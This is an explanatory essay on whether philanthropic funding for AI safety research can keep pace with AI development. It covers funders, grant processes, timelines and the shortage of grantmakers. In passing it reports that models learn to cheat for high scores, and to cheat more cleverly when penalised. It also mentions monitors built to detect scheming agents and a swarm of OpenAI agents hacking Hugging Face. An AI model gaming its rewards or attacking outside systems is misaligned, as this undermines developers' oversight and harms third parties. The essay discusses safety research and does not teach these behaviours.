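# Whether philanthropic funding for AI safety research can keep pace with AI development

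## Who pays for AI safety research, and how a donation becomes research

AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical work to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended (alignment), understand what is going on inside it (interpretability), or limit the damage it could do if its goals turned out wrong (control). The field also includes testing models for dangerous abilities (evaluation), security against theft and misuse, and training new researchers, which funders call field-building. Some funders count related work on AI law and policy in their AI safety totals and others don't, which is partly why totals for the same year differ.

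AI companies do much of this research themselves, and donors fund much of the research done elsewhere. AI is changing fast, but a gift has to pass through a foundation, a grant decision and a round of hiring before it produces any findings. Whether philanthropy can keep pace therefore depends on how much donors give and how long the money takes to become research.

The largest of these donors' organisations, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), built its AI programme around transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers pictured something much smaller, and he charted six measures of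 human well-being and power across recorded history to show what he meant. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war, so an AI that made office work a third faster would fall well short of the definition.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Timelines matter to donors because they affect which grants are worth making. If transformative AI is three years away, for example, a five-year doctorate that starts today will end too late.

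### Companies, governments and donors

Companies pay for safety research on their own models, and they can stop. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Both dates come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field based on one author's table of 323 documented events.

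Companies also pay outsiders, though the sums on record are modest. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies to set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received over $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, was to build external monitors that check an AI agent for signs of scheming. Some companies give computing capacity instead of cash. Nvidia committed what it valued at $250 million of compute over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

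Governments started funding AI safety research later than philanthropists did, but they now put substantial money into a field that for years had one main donor. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, with smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is doubtful because its dataset must be missing most of the philanthropic grants of recent years. The dataset holds about $335 million of itemised grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving's public grant lists show more than that for 2025 alone.

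Some research funds also combine money from different kinds of funders. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Separate totals for government, company and philanthropic funding therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about where to count a fund like this.

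Donors can offer independence more easily than the other two can. A company has little reason to pay for research that might delay its own product. Cari Tuna, who directs much of the largest fortune in the field, told a Stanford audience that companies have strong reasons to make AI powerful and no comparable reasons to make sure it enters the world safely, Observer reported. Some funders protect their independence by limiting whose money they accept. The Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund, takes none from major AI companies or their employees.

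### The philanthropic funders

The best public list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date for grant seekers, prospective donors and people who want to work in grantmaking. The table below follows the 1 November 2026 edition. The staff figures are estimates and cover only full-time posts on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
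|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Its own upper limit, all focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Results of its main 2026 round |
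| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 | Giving to date, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 | €50M spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Giving to date, scaled up to a year |
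| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Compiler's estimate |

These organisations do different jobs. Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. Several of the small funds exist to make quick grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the fund in the last row.

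Some of these figures are estimates or upper limits, not counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 figure comes from a published list of recommended grants. For the OpenAI Foundation, the compiler scaled up the amount in a June statement, which said the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. By November the Foundation had not published a list of those grants. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

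Estimates of Longview Philanthropy's giving are uncertain. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for the year by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses Longview's target of $200 million, taken from hiring materials that Longview has since removed. If the June total was right and current, Longview had nearly met that target by midsummer, but if some of the increase came from older grants that were added to the website late, doubling it was a mistake. No public information settles the question. The 2025 figure is also uncertain, since Longview reported giving over $50 million that year across nuclear and AI risks in one post, and over $75 million across all its work in a later job advertisement.

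Even the largest figure, $409 million for Coefficient Giving, depends on what one counts. It is the sum of the public grant lists of two of the organisation's funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for 2025, covering technical safety, security and field-building. The public lists also omit some very large grants, including the $160 million approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

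The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform that year, so that money probably appears in both rows. The compiler thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. That seems right for the 2025 column, since Coefficient Giving alone makes up over 70% of the total.

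Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that it launched in August 2026. Trace covers grants since 2007 and by November tracked $3.5 billion of them. But Manifund warns that AI does most of the sorting of grants into causes, and that where a funder reports nothing, the total is Manifund's best guess.

### How one fortune came to carry the field

Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of Good Ventures' partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy first examined AI risk in a 2015 report that it described as a shallow investigation. Around the same time, the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose conference in Puerto Rico that January had helped to start the field. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy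 spent $1.2 million on technical safety in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016.

In 2017 the figure jumped to $43 million, of which $30 million was a single grant for general support to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit lab. Forbes India reported that the couple got no stake in the company OpenAI later became. Someone reading a funding chart could easily mistake the 2017 peak for a burst of research projects. The grant also looks odd in hindsight, because safety money went to what is now one of the main companies competing to develop AI. Open Philanthropy spread its grants more widely after that. In 2019 it put $55 million over five years into a new policy centre at Georgetown University, and its technical spending peaked at $82 million in 2021.

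In 2022, AI safety briefly had a second big donor, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. The fund gave the field somewhere between $19 million and $32 million from February to August. FTX collapsed in November, and some recipients had to return money. Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund continued, at $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024 across all its causes, but the field again relied heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna.

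AI safety research still depends on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna more than the table suggests. Moskovitz personally funded $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. This money isn't counted twice, but it comes from the same fortune as the couple's giving through Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported more than $200 million from people other than the couple, out of more than $1 billion for all causes, including malaria and farm animals.

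### From a promise to a payment

A donation usually starts as a pledge, a public promise to give money later without naming a recipient. Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to give away at least half their wealth.

A pledge does not immediately provide money for research, because large fortunes consist mostly of company shares. The owner has to sell the shares or give them to a charitable body before a grant can be made. That body is typically a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. If the company has only recently listed on a stock market, a lock-up may also prevent insiders from selling their shares for a period, or in some cases from giving them away. Fifteen years after the pledge, Good Ventures held about $10 billion and Moskovitz still had $11 billion in his own name, according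 to the Forbes India figures.

A grantmaker then finds possible grants, investigates them and recommends the good ones to the funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker usually talks to a promising person or organisation and writes a short note for senior staff. If they agree, the grantmaker investigates, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker then sends a longer write-up to senior staff, who decide within a week or two. Coefficient Giving says it sped this process up in 2026, and a typical grant now needs only one active sign-off besides the grantmaker's.

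Once a grant is conditionally approved, Coefficient Giving generally doesn't pay it directly. It recommends the grant to Good Ventures or another partner that holds the funds, and the partner runs its own legal checks. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says an award is not final until those checks end. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants go through. The median wait for payment in 2024 was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

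The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. It also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants between rounds.

### An invented grant

A hypothetical lab in Chicago has eight researchers who study whether AI models hide their abilities during tests. In January, it asks a funder for $6 million over three years.

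The grantmaker will want to know what the lab would do with more money or with less. Suppose that $2 million a year pays for six new researchers and the computing time they need. With $5 million a year the lab could hire fifteen, but its two senior people couldn't supervise them and the work would suffer. The lab's room for more funding, meaning the extra money it could use well in a given period, is $2 million for the first year, even though it could spend $5 million. If two of the new hires turn out to be good managers, that room may grow to $4 million by the third year.

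The next step is to compare the proposal with the funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which the funder declines. In global health, Coefficient Giving requires each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Nobody can calculate this with much confidence for a study of deceptive AI models, so grantmakers compare grants with each other instead. In a discussion of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one grantmaker described keeping a rough idea of a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making, and asking how many of those the same money would buy. If the breakeven grant is $100,000, the Chicago lab costs as much as 60 of them. If those 60 grants would be expected to do more good than the lab, the lab falls below the bar, however good its work is. The method is only as reliable as the grantmaker's sense of what a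 breakeven grant looks like, and two grantmakers may well disagree about that.

Suppose the investigation ends in June, the funder approves a $6 million grant to the lab two weeks later, and the first $2 million arrives in July. The funder's commitment, the money it has approved, is $6 million, and its disbursement, the money it has paid out, is $2 million so far. A chart of commitments will show $6 million this year and nothing for the next two, while a chart of disbursements will show $2 million in each of the three years. Both charts are correct, but someone who compares one year's commitments with another year's disbursements could see a boom or collapse in funding that never happened.

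The gap between money committed and money paid out hardly matters for small, short grants, but it can be very large for big new funders. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million, about 6% less. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had disbursed nearly $200 million, according to an *Inside Philanthropy* report that Manifund cites.

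After a grant is paid out, the lab still has to hire people and do the research. By Christmas the Chicago lab may have filled two of its six posts and spent a fraction of the money it has in the bank. A real lab, FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won that sum in commitments during 2025 and that the money would allow it to expand its research significantly. The announcement describes capacity for future research, which is the stage the Chicago lab has reached in July. New staff need computing time, equipment and office space, as *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* points out, and they may then work for months or years without finding anything.

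Sometimes a small grant leads to a large organisation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how $143,000 in August 2023 started a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund picked the example for a fundraising appeal, so it is weak evidence of how the average small grant turns out. It also shows only that the grant led to more funding, not whether the research made any AI system safer.

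Somebody has to use the result for that to happen. If the Chicago lab finds a way to catch models that hide their abilities, an AI company could run the test before releasing a model. The government institutes that test models in Washington and London could also adopt it, as could the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, expected the office to hold binding powers over frontier AI from August 2026. The funder can encourage all of them to use the test but can't make them, and a grant that pays only for the research leaves the lab to persuade them on its own time.

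## The case for giving far more, starting now

A funder that expects months of investigation, hiring and persuasion between a gift and its effect has an obvious reason to start early. The case for much larger AI safety budgets depends on that delay. Its supporters seldom set it out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems could do more harm as they become more capable.
2. Safety research takes calendar time, and more money later can't buy all of that time back.
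3. AI systems are becoming capable faster than most people expected.
4. So donors should give much more now, without waiting until the danger is plain.

Nobody has good numbers for how harm grows as AI becomes more capable. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites one informed guess, from a survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). They estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Leading models reached some of those abilities within months.

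More capable models may also be harder to correct. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued in lectures in November 2026 that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), some models learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise the cheating. Christiano doesn't think the available fixes are reliable yet. If he is right, researchers will have to keep working on the problem as models become more capable.

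The case depends most on the claim about calendar time. A donor who waits for a disaster before funding the hypothetical Chicago lab won't get two new researchers until a year after the disaster. If donors could instead buy finished research whenever they needed it, they could leave their money invested until they saw which dangers were real, even if AI progressed rapidly.

A disaster may also provoke a bad response. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna compares AI with nuclear power. She thinks the United States regulated nuclear power almost out of existence after early accidents that more careful rules might have prevented. Governments could write such rules for AI, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, doesn't expect them to move as fast as donors can. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy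 can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

AI companies accept at least part of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that alignment research has to keep pace as systems grow more capable. It announces a $7.5 million grant, about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution alone, though OpenAI also pays for its own research.

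### A billion dollars in a year

In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity (preventing catastrophic pandemics) published an account of how far the organisation had acted on this argument. The table shows the totals from that account alongside figures for technical research from Berger's annual letter, published in March.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
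|---|---|---|---|
| AI: technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Technical AI safety research alone | $46M | $157M | no figure |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work in the top row, slightly more than in all of 2025. Multiplying that by twelve would not give a reliable annual figure, because some of these commitments cover several years.

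The 2026 jump seems to have surprised even the grantmakers. In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because Coefficient Giving would rather start new organisations that could grow later than give existing ones more money. Six months later, his colleague expected the total to nearly triple. Either the grantmakers had found far more good proposals than they expected, or they had become more willing to fund similar ones. According to the September post, the first explanation is correct, and the organisation still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones.

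That explanation has some outside support. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the organisation, wrote when it was still called Open Philanthropy that his team had been surprised to find so few excellent proposals ready for funding. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, remembers struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, then seeing plenty in 2024 and more still in 2025. That fund also covers other causes, and these accounts don't show that the applicant pool improved threefold in six months. But the supply of good proposals does seem to have grown.

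### The reasons for the hurry

Coefficient Giving's main reason is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. According to the September post, many experts have brought their forecasts forward. Its author has too, citing rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of agentic coding (AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision), record revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and daily experience of using AI.

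These observations overlap a good deal. Companies presumably earn more partly because their coding agents have improved, and the experts who changed their minds were probably watching the same products. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but AI could be useful without causing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post also gives no probability for any date, so it will be hard to judge later whether it was right.

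Berger is more persuasive because he came to the same view as a sceptic. He spent most of his time at the organisation on global health, and for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and the people whose short timelines he had doubted forecast it better than he did. He also admits in a footnote that bubbles form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

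Coefficient Giving's other reason for giving early is that it expects new donors to enter the field, though it doesn't know how many or when, and it wants organisations to be ready to use their gifts well. Charities need time to hire and plan, so it values a dollar today above a dollar in two years. If the new donors do arrive, this would be a good reason to give early even if transformative AI were decades away.

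In a discussion with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and critic of large-scale philanthropy, suggested another reason to give soon. Some AI executives predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people at most intellectual work, will bring material abundance. If so, fewer causes will need donations afterwards, so donors who believe the prediction should spend before it comes true.

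To spend at this rate, Coefficient Giving had to shorten its investigations and leave more decisions to the grantmakers who know each case best. It had already tried a new approval process on a 2025 call for technical safety proposals, and the team responsible made more than 200 grants that year. It also makes bigger grants now. Most of its AI and biosecurity grants above $20 million date from 2026.

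Grantmakers also encourage the strongest organisations to ask for more, especially for computing power and salaries. A team formed in 2025 under Claire Zabel plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other teams spread their grants across short and long timelines. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main limit. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from a charity that Coefficient Giving funds, warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the field's new money by years.

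### Four grants

The September post names four AI grants together worth a little over $300 million, nearly a third of the total expected for the year.

The largest went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 and brought together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus. It aims to establish, in advance, reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so in situations nobody can test. One of its methods is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can spot the truth. Resolution hopes to prove that training models this way converges on safe behaviour, given enough time and data and some assumptions about how the model learns. It says all of its research bets could fail.

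Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on the organisation's hiring and need for computing power. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July and puts the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI in its early days as a nonprofit. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even with 80 staff, the full grant works out at $2 million per person, and a good part of it will pay for computing because Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research.

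That plan may give donors a reason to wait, because if AI systems soon become good at alignment research, a dollar in 2028 might buy more of it than a dollar today. Resolution's founders would reply that somebody first has to learn how to use such systems. AI models make plausible mistakes, and researchers need ways to tell those mistakes from progress. The founders also say they aren't confident that automation will work in time. This seems a good reason to pay for the people and methods now, but a weaker reason to pay for computing years ahead. Tying part of the grant to computing needs was therefore sensible.

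Redwood Research did pioneering work on AI control. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reported, and grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's recent work is the best example of why early funding can matter. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that infrastructure of this kind clearly would not exist without philanthropy. A group founded in response to the attack couldn't have investigated it that summer. But Redwood helped explain the attack only after it had happened, and years of research on controlling AI agents hadn't prevented it.

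Coefficient Giving has renewed its funding for Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is more than double what it gave over the previous four years, and it raises average annual funding from less than $8.5 million to nearly $23 million. The increase fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. The money will expand Epoch's work on data and on tests of AI models, and fund new programmes on the economics of AI.

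The smallest of the four, at $10 million, was the quickest. Coefficient Giving approved the money for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after the first conversation. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026. He had planned to go to OpenAI, but in September he founded the institute with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work alongside AI researchers, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The first semester starts in January.

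The $10 million is in effect a first instalment. The institute aims for 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to its recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A hundred mathematicians would use up $10 million quickly, and Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute was still looking for other funders in November. When it asks Coefficient Giving for more, it may already have dozens of staff, and the funder will find it harder to say no.

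### An earlier appeal to other donors

Eleven months before the September post, Coefficient Giving (then still Open Philanthropy) asked other people to fund AI safety, using an argument that relied less on how soon transformative AI might come. It explained that Good Ventures turns down some excellent grants, including some to conservative policy groups. Policy organisations often need donors who fit their politics or their country. A field with one dominant funder also suffers from that funder's mistakes, and Open Philanthropy admitted to a serious one. It had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

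For these reasons, the organisation said it could usually offer other donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar. No outsider can check that figure, and the people who produced it were asking for donations. If it's even roughly right, a billion dollars from a range of donors would do more good than the same amount largely from Good Ventures. The appeal said that many of the best organisations want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, but Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results.

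The appeal also compared AI safety with climate change. Donors gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, which Open Philanthropy estimated was about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. If Manifund's figures, which suggest $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, are right, the ratio has fallen to between five and eight. Both ratios are a fair sign of how neglected the field is, but they don't measure how much money it needs.

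### Does the need grow with the models?

Some safety work becomes more expensive as models improve. Evaluators need longer and harder tests for a model that can work alone for a day than for one that can only answer questions. A company needs better security when its model becomes worth stealing. If Christiano is right about cheating, researchers will also have to repeat some of their work on each new generation.

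Other work costs much the same however strong the models are. A proof about debate doesn't need more mathematicians when models get stronger, and if its assumptions hold, it should cover the next model too. The cost of an introductory course on AI safety depends on its teachers and students. Some work should even get cheaper, since AI models can now write much of the code for an experiment.

So the argument supports spending sooner much better than it supports spending in proportion to capability. If a problem has a fixed cost, faster AI progress brings the deadline forward but doesn't change the cost. Suppose a proof needs 20 researchers for four years. If transformative AI is ten years away, a donor can wait a few years before paying for them. If it is four years away, the donor has to pay now, but the total is still 80 researcher-years. Doubling the budget every time models double some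 measure of ability would make no sense here.

A better reason for budgets to rise with capability is that stronger models give researchers more to work on. A group studying deception learns more from a model that can deceive. Berger's letter says that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments easier, and that money and people, rather than good research directions, had become the main constraints. This explains the growth in technical grants better than a general rise in danger does. It also implies a limit, since more capable models don't justify funding weak experiments once the good ones are funded.

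In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on AI politics in Washington, Leicht argues that spending too much money on advocacy, too narrowly and visibly, can rouse opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. A study of deceptive models is much less likely to provoke a backlash.

### If AI takes longer

The September post expresses uncertainty about short timelines and says most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if they turn out to be wrong. That seems right for the four grants. Epoch's data would also be useful in a decade of slow AI progress. Mathematicians new to AI safety would have more time to become good at it, and Resolution's theorists more time to find their proofs. Redwood's work is more likely to become obsolete, because methods for controlling today's agents may not suit whatever replaces them.

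But even work worth doing may not be worth doing this fast. If donors had 20 years, they could fund Resolution for a year, see whether its AI systems produced anything, and then decide about the rest of the money. The field would lose less to rushed hiring, and later donors would know more about which research had worked.

Giving quickly also uses up a fortune. Coefficient Giving expected to give away about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to Smith. Moskovitz and Tuna had about $21 billion in late 2025, not counting donor-advised funds, so at that rate their money would last roughly a decade without new donors or investment gains. They may not mind, since they want to give away most of it as quickly as they can. Tuna said in remarks published by Stanford PACS (2026) that the couple were approaching a rate that would eventually spend it all.

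AI development might also stall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people what would happen to the field if the value of the leading AI companies collapsed. One replied that it might be fine, because safety funding would matter much less in that world. If so, a donor who saves money for a slow future is saving it for a time when it would do less good. But a charity that tripled its staff on a three-year grant would have to dismiss many of them if nobody renewed the grant.

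### What faster decisions cost

A longer investigation catches more bad proposals, but whether another three months is worthwhile depends heavily on timelines. Suppose one fast grant in five fails and a longer investigation would catch half of those failures, saving 10% of the money. If transformative AI is three years away, a three-month delay uses up about 8% of the time left, so the two options are nearly equal. If it is ten years away, the delay uses up 2.5%, and the longer investigation is the better choice. These failure rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but on any plausible numbers shorter checks are easier to defend when transformative AI is closer.

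Funders with little time tend to choose people they already trust. Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender thezvi put in far more than the required hours, but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on heuristics. All four of Coefficient Giving's grants fit that pattern. Redwood and Epoch were existing grantees, Irving had been chief scientist of a government institute, and Tsimerman had just won his field's highest prize. It was reasonable to trust them quickly, but an unknown researcher with a better idea would probably have waited longer or never got a first conversation.

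A quick review of one proposal can also miss its effects on other organisations. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers already holds back new organisations, and that their own hiring may make it worse. They don't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. A grantmaker could correctly judge Resolution's application to be excellent and still overestimate how much the field would gain.

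Coefficient Giving has reduced some of these risks by paying in stages. It made nearly a third of Resolution's money conditional, and it started Tsimerman's institute with a sum that was small compared with the institute's ambitions. Weak accountability is harder to fix. Reich argues that large-scale giving deserves scrutiny because it is a form of power. One funder provides most of the field's money, and its typical grant now needs the active agreement of just two people.

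### What the totals measure

Coefficient Giving's September post says its goal is to make progress on the problems, not to move money, and that it puts impact first when the two conflict. It treats the dollar figures as a proxy for how many promising grants it is finding and how quickly it approves them, and doesn't claim that they show the world is safer. Because its own grantmakers judge which grants are promising, the totals would also rise if those grantmakers lowered their standards.

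Better evidence comes from cases where people outside the field's own circle used the work, and the 2025 appeal lists several. Open Philanthropy paid a Stanford professor to create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators use to check new models before release. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up the kind of control research that Redwood began. These examples show that people with some influence over AI systems found the research useful, though they don't prove that anyone is safer. Both took years, and most of the money committed in 2026 has yet to pay for any research.

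## The view that people who can place the money are the limit

A few dozen people decide where most of this money goes. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Even 90 people is very few for a field that expects almost $2 billion in a year, and some funders now think grantmakers are scarcer than money.

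The fullest statement of this view is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruitment post from May by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through gifts and investments, and that most of it depended on a tiny number of advisers. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

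He also said that Coefficient Giving had trouble recruiting. It routinely hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and when a strong candidate turned down an offer, it often left the post empty. It had closed a call for proposals because it wanted the staff for other work.

Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, gave similar evidence. The organisation's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or roughly 26% to 36% a year, while its AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 alone. He had regularly seen proposals that plausibly deserved funding turned down or left in a queue because nobody had time to look at them properly. This is the best evidence for a shortage, since it concerns grants that a funder failed to make. Hazell was about to join Astralis, which also needs grantmakers, so he had some interest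 in finding a shortage. But he also admitted that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Unspent money can also lose value, because much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on AI companies. Chen asked one person about a crash who had used Claude to estimate the chance that those companies would lose roughly 80% of their value within two years. Claude's estimate was 10%, and the person would have guessed higher.

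### Answering applications and starting organisations

The hypothetical Chicago lab came to its funder with a team, a plan and a budget. Grantmakers call this passive grantmaking, though they often reshape the plan before funding it. Active grantmaking starts without an applicant. The grantmaker identifies a gap in the field, recruits someone to found an organisation to fill it, and helps that person get started. According to lukeprog, dozens of new projects needed to be started this way, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors.

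A grantmaker who wants the scorecard to exist has to work out what would make it credible, write an outline, and find people who could run it. Most of them already have good jobs and say no. When somebody agrees, she may help with the first hires and the legal set-up, and the first grant might be $1 million. A colleague who renews Redwood Research's funding directs about $35 million a year to a group their organisation has known for years. Active grantmaking therefore takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, and lukeprog expected his team to spend most of the time gained from new hires on it and the strategy work behind it.

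This makes the promise of $30 million per new hire harder to interpret. Someone who spends the year looking for founders will probably grant less money than someone who handles large renewals. And if the new hire takes over a $30 million renewal from a busy colleague, that money would have been granted anyway, so the gain is whatever the colleague does with the freed time.

The case for more grantmakers therefore depends on whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, who commented on the post in July, thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. He argued that extra grantmakers would then be useful only if they could create good applicants, which he expected to be very hard. He asked for evidence. lukeprog had reported strong success, much of it with founders from outside the organisation's usual network, but he didn't name the organisations they had built. Hazell's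 best examples were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders mostly can't check either account.

Scher's description doesn't fit every part of the field. UK AISI, a British institute, runs the Alignment Project. In the project's first funding round, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Researchers with alignment projects will clearly apply if invited. People who want to start an auditing firm or a company scorecard may be much rarer.

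### A call for founders

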